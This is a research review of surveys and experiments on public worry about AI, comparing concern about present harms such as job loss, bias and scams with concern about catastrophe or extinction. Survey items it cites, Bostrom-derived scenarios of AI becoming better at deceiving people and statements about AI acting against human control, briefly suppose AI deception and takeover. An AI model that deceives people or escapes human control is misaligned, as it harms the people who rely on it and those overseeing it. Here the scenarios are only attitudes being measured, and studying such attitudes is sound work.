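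However, Pew did not use such a scale. Respondents could say that AI would do this better, worse or about the same, or that they were not sure. If we number these answers 1 to 4 in that order, the national percentages that McClain and colleagues report (19, 37, 20 and 23) give an average of 2.47. The four groups' averages, weighted by size, also come to 2.47. A high average therefore seems to mean that more people answered "about the same" or "not sure". The Moderate Skeptics were often unsure on other questions too, with 35% unsure whether they would ever trust AI, so their high average may reflect uncertainty rather than a low opinion of AI drivers. The trust explanation also assumes that this group has the second-highest distrust of AI, but it ranks third in the published figures.

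Clearer differences in kind appear when researchers ask about benefits as well as risks. Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, applied latent class analysis to both in a national sample of 2,700 Americans and found five groups. Their sizes, as Rafe and colleagues give them, were:

- negative (33.3%), who thought the risks outweighed the benefits
- ambivalent (28.5%), who saw high risks and high benefits
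- tepid (24.0%), who saw slightly more benefit than risk
- ambiguous (7.5%), who saw moderate risks and benefits
- indifferent (6.6%), who saw little of either

The ambivalent and the indifferent both see AI's risks and benefits as roughly balanced, but one group expects a great deal from AI and the other very little. The four groups therefore don't fit on a single scale from unworried to worried, and people's views of the benefits are partly separate from their views of the risks. The survey provides no evidence on whether worry about catastrophe is separate from worry about present harms. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) appears to describe the same survey, which asked how risky AI would be for democratic society, most Americans and the respondent personally, but did not ask about extinction.

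### Concern and views on regulation

Rafe and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely answers to the nine questions were related. V is 0 when the answers to two questions are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 between pairs of the six concerns, but only from 0.09 to 0.17 between each concern and the question on regulation.

The gap is wider than it looks from these values of V, because V depends on the number of answer options. V is the square root of χ²/(*n*(*k* − 1)), where χ² measures how far the joint answers are from what we would expect if the two questions were unrelated, and *k* is the number of options on the question that has fewer. Since *k* − 1 is 4 for two concerns but 2 for a concern and the regulation question, the same χ² produces a larger V for the second pair.

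The link weakens at the highest levels of concern. The share who fear that regulation will not go far enough rises from 44% among Moderate Skeptics to 65% among Concerned Pragmatists, but only to 67% in the Extreme Alarm group, whose members are extremely rather than very concerned about nearly everything.

The wording probably explains much of this. Pew asked people which of two government failings worried them more, so their answers depend on their views of government as well as of AI. Someone who is terrified of AI may be even more afraid of giving officials power over it. Support for stricter rules is therefore a poor measure of worry about AI, even about its present harms.

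### Who belongs to which group

Rafe and colleagues next tested which traits predict which group a person belongs to. They report odds ratios, with the Concerned Pragmatists as the reference group. The 1.96 for men, for example, means that a man's odds of being AI Ambivalent instead of a Concerned Pragmatist are 1.96 times those of a woman with the same other traits. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

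| Trait (compared with) | AI Ambivalent | Moderate Skeptics | Extreme Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | 1.96* | 1.19* | 0.90 |
| Aged 65 or over (30–49) | 0.49* | 0.86 | 0.70* |
| Black (white) | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.40* |
| Hispanic (white) | 1.64* | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Republican (Democrat) | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.20* |
| Independent (Democrat) | 1.30 | 2.09* | 0.79 |
| Ideology, per step on a five-point scale | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90* |

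Because the groups differ mainly in overall worry, these traits mainly predict overall worry about present harms. Comparing the groups can't show whether a trait predicts worry about one harm better than another. Gender may predict worry about some harms better than others. McClain and colleagues found minimal differences between men and women in the general public on most of the concerns, but 63% of women were highly concerned about AI weakening human connection, compared with 52% of men.

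Older people were less likely to be in either the least or the most worried group. The results of a newer survey partly match this. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,519 adults who were asked in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Among people aged 65 and over, 44% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 57% of those aged 18 to 25. In the Pew data, however, adults under 30 were no more likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in the Extreme Alarm group.

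Politics had small effects. The 95% confidence interval for Republicans in the Extreme Alarm group runs from 1.00 to 1.45, so their difference from Democrats is barely statistically significant. The figure for independents is higher, but they make up only about 6% of adults because the analysis counts anyone who leans towards a party as a member of it. Rafe and colleagues think a partisan pattern that was absent in 2020 is beginning to form. The two surveys from the University of Wisconsin-Madison show no such trend. In 2020, Calice and colleagues found that 76% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for democratic society. In 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose one of the top two answers for society as a whole.

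Until someone checks how ideology was coded, it is unclear whether liberals or conservatives are more likely to be extremely alarmed. Rafe and colleagues' list of variables has the scale running from very conservative to very liberal, but their results table labels it liberal to conservative. Their text follows the table and concludes that liberals are slightly more likely to be extremely alarmed. If the list is correct, conservatives are. The effect is not trivial, since a ratio of 0.90 per step compounds to 0.66 over the four steps from one end of the scale to the other.

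Together, the traits predicted little. McFadden's pseudo-R², the proportion by which the traits improve the model's log-likelihood, was 0.025. It tends to be lower than the proportion of variance explained. Cox and Snell's R², which is closer to that proportion, is about 0.06 when calculated using the published group sizes. This is similar to the Clearer Thinking study, in which 12 traits explained 8% of the variation in average concern.

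Rafe and colleagues also formed four groups separately among Republicans and among Democrats, to see whether the same patterns of answers emerged. Tucker's congruence coefficient, which equals 1 when two profiles have the same shape, was 0.96, but the lowest value was 0.79, below the 0.85 they had set as acceptable. The coefficient tends to be high when profiles contain only positive numbers. For example, if one group spread its answers evenly over five options and another gave them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it would still be 0.88. The two parties' worries probably have a similar structure, but they may be less alike than 0.96 suggests. The coefficient also does not measure whether one party worries more.

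### Worry about ordinary driving

The same Pew survey asked people how much of a problem six driving hazards were in their local communities. For example, 78% of adults called drivers distracted by their phones a major problem (Pew Research Center, 2024). Rafe and colleagues compared the four groups' answers, scoring a major problem as 1, a minor problem as 2 and no problem as 3.

The Extreme Alarm group rated each of the six hazards as more serious than any other group did, though often by a small margin. On phone distraction, where lower means more serious, it averaged 1.19, compared with 1.20 for Concerned Pragmatists, 1.39 for Moderate Skeptics and 1.45 for the AI Ambivalent. People who worried more about AI also tended to rate speeding, drunk driving and danger to cyclists as more serious, even though these hazards have nothing to do with AI.

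Rafe and colleagues interpret this as support for the Cultural Theory of Risk, which holds that people judge many different dangers through the same worldview. But their only measures of worldview were party and ideology, which predicted little. The same pattern would appear if some people worry more about everything, or if some tend to choose the strongest answer available.

The overlap is modest. Judging by the published averages, group membership explains between 0.6 and 4 percent of the variation in how people rated each hazard, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.2. If a general tendency to worry were the only link between AI worry and these ratings, and affected both equally, it would explain a share of the variation in AI worry equal to that correlation, or 8 to 20 percent. That is probably an underestimate, because a three-option question about local traffic is a weak measure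 of how much someone worries in general.

A general tendency to worry would raise concern about both scams and extinction, even in people who see no connection between them. Researchers who survey both concerns could account for this by also asking about a few hazards unrelated to AI, then checking how much of the correlation between the AI concerns remains among people who rate those hazards similarly.

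## Personality, values and scales that separate kinds of AI fear

Traits other than a general tendency to worry could also contribute to both kinds of AI worry. Wissing and Reinhard (2018) provide the most direct test of these other traits. In a study of 325 people, they measured perceived risk from narrow AI and from artificial general intelligence separately, then examined how the same personality traits related to each.

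The traits came from two standard sets. The Big Five are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions). The Dark Triad traits are Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (impulsive and callous behaviour) and narcissism.

Wissing and Reinhard found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted perceived risk from narrow AI, even after they controlled for the Big Five and for what the three dark traits have in common. The dark traits were also associated with perceived risk from general AI among participants who said they knew about machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. The predictors of perceived risk from the two kinds of AI therefore overlapped, at least in that group.

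Knowledge could have this effect without changing anyone's attitude. When answers contain random error, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the answers' reliability, the share of their variance that isn't noise. Suppose a trait truly correlates at 0.25 with perceived risk from general AI. If informed people's answers have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.22. If less informed people are mostly guessing and their answers have a reliability of 0.3, it is 0.14. The trait would matter equally in both groups but be much harder to detect in the second.

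A significant link in one group also doesn't show that the link is weaker in the other. In the full sample of 325, a correlation of about 0.11 is significant, but in a subgroup of 100 it would have to be about 0.20.

The larger problem is that the two risk measures differ in more than the kind of AI. Wissing and Reinhard based the narrow-AI measure on risks that the public had perceived in earlier research. For general AI, participants judged how plausible and how probable scenarios from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom were. In these scenarios, an AI becomes better at deceiving people as it becomes more intelligent. The answers measure how likely participants thought the scenarios were, not how much they worried about them, and such deception need not end in catastrophe.

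The deception scenarios may also seem more plausible to people high in the dark traits, because a person who readily manipulates others may find it easy to believe that a clever machine would do the same. Machiavellianism could then predict belief in AI deception but not worry about an AI-made pandemic or a war fought by machines.

The link between dark traits and fear of narrow AI is also uncertain. Stein and colleagues measured the same three traits in 298 Americans. Adding them to the Big Five, age and gender improved the prediction of general attitude to AI by less than one percentage point (p = 0.52). That attitude score covers both hopes and fears, so a trait that raised both would seem to have no effect.

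### Fear of job loss and fear of an AI revolt

A newer survey has separate scales for a present harm and for something close to catastrophe. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults from Sakarya University in Türkiye in 2024. Participants rated their agreement with 63 statements, grouped into nine scales. The job replacement scale has six statements, such as "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses." The scale for what Uğur and Dursun call cybernetic revolt has three, such as "AI may one day act against human control." Losing control to AI is part of catastrophic risk, although that statement doesn't specify how severe or lasting the loss would be.

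The factor analysis produced nine factors, with job replacement and revolt on separate ones. Every statement loaded between 0.51 and 0.84 on its own factor and no higher than 0.30 on any other. Yet the job and revolt scales correlated at 0.417, only a little below the average of 0.48 between pairs of worries in Clearer Thinking's survey, where a single factor dominated.

Gender is the most informative trait in these data. Women scored 0.15 points higher than men on fear of revolt (p = 0.040), and men scored 0.11 points higher than women on job anxiety (p = 0.039). Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the nine scales tested, so Uğur and Dursun treat both as exploratory.

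But whether gender predicts the two fears differently is a separate question, which can be tested with the published figures. The gender gaps are equivalent to correlations of about 0.06 and -0.06 with being a woman. Given the correlation of 0.417 between the fears, the test from Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin gives a *Z* of about 3.8. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in 7,000 tries, so it remains significant after correcting for all 36 pairs of the nine scales.

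The two gaps are each weak, but they point in opposite directions, and the direct test uses both. A single general factor can't easily produce this pattern. But the effects are tiny, and the participants were volunteers recruited through mailing lists, social media and public institutions. If the men in the sample had jobs that AI threatens more, that could explain their greater job anxiety.

Experience with AI presents the opposite problem, an apparent difference between the fears that is probably not real. Among the 558 participants who used AI, both fears varied with how long they had used it. People with six or more years of use scored 0.6 points higher on fear of revolt than people with a year or less. On job anxiety, people with four or five years of use scored 0.32 points higher than the newest users. Only the job result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.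 The correction multiplied the smallest p-value by nine and the next smallest by eight, raising the job result from 0.003 to 0.027 and the revolt result from 0.007 to 0.056. Because the corrected values fall so close to either side of 0.05, they are no evidence that experience predicts one fear and not the other.

Uğur and Dursun did not measure the Big Five, politics or values. Their regression predicted only general AI anxiety and used job anxiety as a predictor, so the comparison of the two fears depends on simple group differences. Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. A preliminary test has 190 degrees of freedom, which matches 20 statements, not 63, and the test statistic for the demographic traits implies that they explained about 4% of the variance in general anxiety, not the reported 8.3%. The gender figures are consistent, but the nine-factor structure needs replication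 by another team.

### How the questions decide the number of factors

Job loss and revolt could form separate factors because the survey had several statements about each. The reliabilities of the two scales imply an average correlation of about 0.88 among the three revolt statements and about 0.42 among the six job statements. A typical job statement and a typical revolt statement would then correlate at about 0.29.

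If someone analysed only these nine statements, the two largest eigenvalues would be about 4.1 and 1.7. A common rule, one of three that Uğur and Dursun used, is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, so the analyst would keep two. If the questionnaire had included only one of the revolt statements, with every correlation unchanged, the second eigenvalue would fall to about 0.8 and the analyst would keep one factor. The same fears would then appear to form one attitude instead of two.

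Counting factors is therefore a poor way to tell whether worry about catastrophe is separate. The correlation between the worries, corrected for noise, is more useful because it depends much less on the number of questions. This correlation is about 0.47 for job loss and revolt.

A scale can also separate AI fears along lines unrelated to present harms and catastrophe. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) groups its questions by what an AI system does: recognise patterns, predict, recommend or decide. In the study, 891 Germans rated how threatening each function was in lending, hiring and medicine, and their answers supported four dimensions. They found systems that decide on their own more threatening than systems that only analyse or advise. Greater autonomy is also part of what makes advanced AI dangerous, but fear of an autonomous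 system can still be fear of a present harm, such as an AI refusing someone a loan.

In *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cai, Xu and colleagues gave a translation of the scale to 654 and then 1,483 people in China, and found that its four dimensions merged into one. In each of the three fields, a single factor accounted for 71 to 74% of the variance in 12 questions, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between questions. Cai and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents think more holistically, or that AI was too new in China for people to distinguish its functions.

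The single factor fits the data well by one measure and poorly by another. The correlations it predicts typically differ from the observed ones by only 0.03 or 0.04. But the RMSEA, an index of misfit that should be low, was about 0.12, above the limit of 0.08 that Cai and colleagues had set. They report these figures only for the one-factor model, so it is unclear how much better four factors would have fit. Neither result applies to worry about catastrophe, since every question is about lending, hiring or medical treatment.

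Judgements of likelihood form different groups again. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), registered US voters rated 18 scenarios. Their likelihood ratings for catastrophic risks clustered with those for geopolitical risks and a financial meltdown. Voters who thought catastrophe likely apparently did not treat it as a separate risk. However, these ratings measure perceived likelihood rather than concern, and people may link catastrophe to war and financial collapse because they think one could lead to another.

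### Scores that blend the worries

Many researchers want a single score and choose their questions to produce one. Stein and colleagues wrote 24 statements and kept 12 for the ATTARI-12, which measures attitude to AI in general rather than to particular uses. They argued that scales with several factors are harder to use and interpret. A single score makes studies easier to compare, but someone who dislikes AI because of job losses can get the same score as someone who fears extinction.

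In their sample of 298 people, each standard deviation increase in agreeableness went with an attitude to AI that was 0.29 standard deviations more favourable. People more inclined to believe in conspiracies were less favourable (-0.22), as were older people (-0.17). Gender made no significant difference. Together, all the traits explained 14% of the variance in attitude, more than the 12 traits in Clearer Thinking's survey explained. However, none of that 14% can be assigned to a particular worry.

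In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2023) measured positive and negative attitudes separately, but the negative subscale combines worries about present harms and catastrophe. It includes statements about AI making errors, organisations using AI unethically, AI being used for spying, and AI taking control of people. They found that agreeable and conscientious people were more forgiving of AI's negative aspects, and that people who distrusted corporations were more negative overall. Distrust of corporations seems likely to matter more for worry about spying than for worry about an AI takeover, but the combined score can't show whether it does.

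*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* measures eight concerns about AI, most of them involving present harms or near-term uses, such as scams, over-policing and robots that care for the elderly. The concern closest to catastrophe is that robots might become conscious, which need not harm anyone. In a regression on 1,189 Americans, women were on average 0.27 points more concerned than men on a seven-point scale. Religious people were also more concerned, while people who trusted science or had used tools such as ChatGPT were less concerned. Political party made no significant difference.

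The scale's reliability of 0.87 does not show whether these traits predict each concern equally. Belief in the precautionary principle, the idea that innovators should understand the dangers before going ahead, was one of the strongest predictors, but it explains little. The survey measured it by asking whether scientists should foresee all the problems "before releasing more AI applications," and agreeing with that is already close to being concerned about AI.

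An older scale has shaped what researchers believe about who fears AI. Liang and Lee built it, according to Kieslich and colleagues, from four items in a survey of American fears: robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. Stein and colleagues cite this research among the evidence that concern is more common among women, older people, ethnic minorities and the less educated. Because the scale combines these items, those groups could be more afraid of losing work, of autonomous machines, or of both.

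Some researchers have asked about both kinds of worry and then combined the answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) measured perceived AI risks to the economy, international security, state capacity and election campaigns, along with existential threats, in 1,850 people. The five items had a reliability of 0.83, which implies an average correlation of about 0.49. The averages in the two American surveys were 0.46 and 0.48, so moderate correlations between AI worries appear to be typical. Because the study combined the five items, it doesn't show whether worry about existential threats has different predictors from the other worries.

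Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, came closer to separating beliefs about human misuse from beliefs about AI takeover. They asked 300 people about ten conspiracy beliefs. In five, governments or other powerful people use AI for purposes such as constant surveillance. In the other five, the AI itself conspires by collecting information to control humanity. The two sets correlated at 0.78, or about 0.9 after correction for noise, and Zhao and colleagues treated them as one variable.

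The correlation of 0.9 is far above the one between job loss and revolt. One reason may be that all ten statements describe a secret plot, so anyone drawn to conspiracy theories would agree with most of them, whoever was behind the plot. A single factor did not fit the statements perfectly (RMSEA = 0.135), but a correlation of 0.9 leaves little room for the two beliefs to have very different predictors.

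Zhao and colleagues found that people who thought AI could operate without human help held more of these beliefs (0.32), and people who thought AI's interests matched human interests held fewer (-0.19). The view that AI is autonomous might well predict fear of an AI plot better than fear of a government plot, and anyone can test this with their public data.

### Values and worldviews

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have regressed worry about present AI harms and worry about AI catastrophe separately on the same moral foundations or cultural worldviews. Moral foundations are the basic concerns people weigh in moral judgements, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Cultural worldviews are broad preferences about how society should work, such as whether individuals should look after themselves or the community should look after everyone.

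Personality and values both seem likely to matter. A person who puts fairness first might worry more about biased decisions than about extinction, and someone who values purity might object to AI companions as unnatural. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) predicts public acceptance of an application from its perceived moral qualities, including how dishonest and how unnatural it seems. Those qualities describe the application rather than the people judging it.

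*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on a finding by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that individualists have more positive attitudes to AI, and notes that researchers have studied culture too little. Stein and colleagues cite a link between egalitarian values and opposition to AI. This fits with Clearer Thinking's survey, in which conservatives were less concerned about inequality, and suggests that egalitarians oppose AI partly because of its effects on inequality. If so, egalitarian values should predict worry about inequality more strongly than worry about extinction, which threatens rich and poor alike.

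### The evidence trait by trait

The table gives the main results for each trait. The catastrophe column includes close proxies, such as fear of an AI revolt and worry about superintelligence, because almost no personality study includes a direct question about extinction.

| Trait | Present harms | Catastrophe or a near substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | women more worried overall in the US, men slightly more worried about jobs in Türkiye | women slightly more afraid of revolt in Türkiye |
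| Age | mixed results | no difference in fear of revolt |
| Big Five | no clear result for separate harms, though anxious people see more threat | no separate result |
| Dark Triad | Machiavellianism and psychopathy predict perceived risk | related to belief in AI deception among people who know machine learning |
| Conspiracy belief | only general attitude tested | only general attitude tested |
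| Religiosity | more religious people more worried | spirituality, but not religiosity, linked to superintelligence |
| Concern for future generations | not tested | not tested |

**Gender.** Women were more concerned than men on the eight-item scale. This agrees with the Pew survey, in which men were more likely to be in the least worried group, and with Clearer Thinking's survey, in which being a woman weakly predicted overall concern. The Turkish result for jobs suggests that this tendency has exceptions.

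*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. This shared ranking doesn't show that demographic traits predict every worry in the same way, because groups can rank worries identically and still differ more on some than on others. For example, if women rated jobs at 4.0 and extinction at 3.0, and men rated them at 3.9 and 2.0, extinction would come last for both, but the gender gap would be ten times as large for extinction as for jobs.

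Older people were less favourable to AI in Stein and colleagues' sample. In the Pew data, they were less likely than people aged 30 to 49 to be in either the most or the least worried group. Uğur and Dursun found no significant age differences on any of their nine scales, including job anxiety and fear of revolt, and age explained at most 1% of the variance in each. These results give little sign that age predicts the two worries differently, though Uğur and Dursun studied only one country and age might do so elsewhere.

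Of the Big Five personality traits, agreeableness is the most consistently linked to attitudes toward AI. More agreeable people had more favourable attitudes in both Stein and colleagues' and Schepman and Rodway's studies, and Stein and colleagues cite a similar result from South Korea. Results for the other traits are less consistent. For example, Schepman and Rodway found introverts more positive about AI, but Stein and colleagues found no significant link with extraversion. All these results come from scores that combine different worries or include hopes.

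The closest evidence on neuroticism and present harms comes from Cai and colleagues. People who scored higher on a general anxiety questionnaire saw more threat from AI in lending (a correlation of 0.19), hiring (0.17) and medicine (0.14). People who reported more positive emotion saw less threat, with correlations between -0.23 and -0.32. A habit of giving high ratings would have made both sets of correlations positive, so emotional disposition seems to play a real part in how threatening present uses of AI look. No one has tested whether it plays the same part in worry about extinction.

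**Conspiracy belief.** Stein and colleagues measured a general readiness to believe in conspiracies, while Zhao and colleagues measured belief in AI conspiracies in particular. Nobody seems to have tested separately whether the general trait predicts worry about present harms and worry about catastrophe. Belief in plots by humans and belief in plots by AI correlate at 0.78, which makes it plausible that the trait would predict both worries when a survey describes the dangers as plots. It might not predict worry about an extinction that nobody intended.

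**Religiosity.** With other traits held equal, the most religious people scored about half a point higher than the least religious on the eight-concern scale, which runs from 1 to 7. The most religious were no less supportive of developing AI. Three of the eight concerns are about robots acting as doctors, carers or children's friends, and in Clearer Thinking's survey, more religious people tended to worry more about relationships with AI. Religious people may therefore be reacting more to machines replacing human contact than to scams or false news.

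Religion can also make people more receptive to AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites research by Karataş and Cutright in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. It also cites a study of Polish students in which strong believers were more prone to fear AI. The only result specific to catastrophe is Clearer Thinking's link between spirituality and worry about superintelligence, which may reflect greater worry about AI in general.

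Concern for future generations has an obvious connection with extinction, which would prevent those generations from existing, and a weaker one with scams or job losses today. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern*, identified people who scored at least 75 out of 100 on concern for the nearest future generations and no lower for those up to a million years away. In a sample of 691, the 185 people who met this standard were more agreeable, open-minded and conscientious than the rest. The study did not examine their views on AI.

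*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2021, 69.2% of respondents agreed that robots or AIs may be harmful to future generations, and 50.7% agreed that they may be harmful to "me personally". These questions measured whom respondents expected AI to harm, but not how much they cared about those people.

Linking results from different studies can't fill the gap. Agreeable people are more concerned about future generations and more favourable to AI, but if both correlations are about 0.2, the correlation between that concern and attitudes to AI could still be anywhere from -0.92 to 1.00.

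## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

The surveys discussed so far measured people's worries once and looked for patterns. An experiment can raise one worry and measure the effect on the other. The main experiments test the distraction hypothesis by showing people extinction warnings and asking them about present harms.

### The case for distraction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and chief executives signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that treating extinction from AI as a global priority could do harm.

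Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have only so much money, and researchers can think about only so many risks. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about what to focus on, so public discussion tends to centre on one subject. If that subject is extinction, they expect regulators, the public and other researchers to give less attention to surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They support some research on extinction, but don't support making it a global priority.

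This conclusion also depends on extinction drawing attention away from AI's present harms. Richards and colleagues themselves expect talk of extinction to distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so some of the attention may come from those subjects rather than from biased algorithms. Extinction stories could also interest new people in AI, and they might then hear about its present harms for the first time.

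Other proponents focus mostly on regulators and funders. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accuse corporate AI labs of using research reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces part of an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which objected that doomsday talk lets executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other communities out. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a similar view to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of technology companies. Bender repeated the accusation in a BBC article, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

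Müller and Spielkamp describe a different mechanism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. If one multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, preventing extinction outranks any harm to people alive now. Someone who accepts this calculation would deliberately give present harms lower priority, even with attention to spare. But few members of the public are likely to reason this way, so the mechanism matters more for foundations and policymakers.

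### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories change what individuals think. They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

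The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Participants judged statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three main measures:

- capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years
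- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it occurred

The first study used capability, the second used likelihood and impact, and the third used all three. The table gives the published effects of reading existential-risk headlines, compared with reading none. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses tested.

| Judgement | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
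| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | 0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | 0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | 0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
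| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | -0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any judgement of immediate risks, and six of the seven estimated effects on those judgements were positive.

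The exception is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment for multiple tests. That alone is not enough to dismiss it, because the adjustment reduces false positives but also makes a real fall easier to miss, and the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. A plausible explanation is that a biased hiring program seems less serious, though no less likely, to people who have just read about the end of humanity.

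The better reason to doubt the result is that the third study did not repeat it. Its p-values imply 95% intervals of about -0.2 to 0.4 for impact and -0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood, so any fall there was probably no more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two studies' impact estimates is a fall of about 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. But the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually explain. Half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American, so the headlines may have affected British participants differently. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but their article gives no results by country, ideology or gender.

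In the third study, participants rated immediate risks higher than existential ones on capability and likelihood, including after reading about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three main questions asked how worried they were.

Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. That is strange if they had human extinction in mind, since hardly anything could matter more. They may have pictured something milder, or given every bad outcome a high score.

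After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that the capability question mixed likelihood with impact, and they replaced it in the second. Yet all the effects they report on existential risks come from that question. The experiments therefore show that extinction headlines changed what people thought AI might do, but it is less clear whether the headlines made anyone more afraid.

### What the headlines reveal about one attitude or several

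If the headlines had changed only judgements of catastrophic risk, the result would be hard to explain by a single general attitude. The third study seems to show this pattern, because on the five-point scale, after adjustment, the headlines had a significant effect on judgements of existential risks but not of immediate risks.

That comparison needs a direct test, which can be done roughly from the published figures. This test assumes that the two ratings correlate at 0.48, the average correlation between worries in Clearer Thinking's survey, and that the margins of error have the same ratio on both scales. The difference between the effects then has a *Z* of about 2.2 on the five-point scale and 1.2 on the ten-point scale, so it is significant only on the five-point scale. The headlines probably raised the judgement about catastrophic risks more, but the evidence is modest.

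A general factor could also produce unequal effects. If the headlines worked only by raising a person's overall view of AI's dangers, each judgement would rise in proportion to its loading on that factor. The effects on immediate risks were between 45% and 64% as large as those on existential risks, so the loadings would need a similar ratio. That is possible, but Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis provides separate evidence against a single factor. Existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors, and Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the two are distinct constructs. The article does not give the correlation between the factors, which would be more informative than the number of factors.

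Even a much clearer effect would not show whether the same people hold both worries. If extinction headlines raised everyone's rating of extinction by half a point and left their rating of bias unchanged, the correlation between the two ratings would stay the same, whether it was 0 or 0.9.

Everyone in Hoes and Gilardi's third study rated both present AI harms and catastrophic risks, and the data are public. If the four groups were equal in size, about 1,200 people rated the risks without reading any headlines, enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.06. If the files include ideology and gender, anyone could test whether either trait predicts the two judgements differently.

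### Brief exposure and missing stories

Defenders of the distraction hypothesis could reply that five headlines take a minute or two to read, while news coverage continues for years. Short texts often have little effect on worry about AI even when they address it directly. In March 2024, researchers gave some Americans a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the text barely increased people's worry about their jobs. Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions had no detectable effect on average concern either. If a warning about jobs barely changes worry about jobs, a few headlines about extinction are unlikely to change it much, even if years of such headlines would.

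Longer exposure can have larger effects on beliefs about catastrophe. Estimates of existential risk rose sharply at the Harvard event, where the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people already familiar with the subject changed their estimates less (the correlation between familiarity and size of change was -0.38). The effect of extinction stories may therefore shrink as people hear more of them. But all three survey measures concerned existential risk, so they can't show whether worry about present harms fell.

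The choice of comparison is a more serious limitation than the length of exposure. In a newspaper, a story about extinction takes space that a story about a wrongful arrest might have filled. Comparing participants who read about extinction with a control group that read no headlines does not measure the effect of that replacement. Suppose stories about present harms raise concern about those harms by 0.3 points and extinction stories leave it unchanged. Replacing the first kind with the second would then leave readers 0.3 points less concerned about present harms than they would have been, even though the extinction stories reduced nobody's concern.

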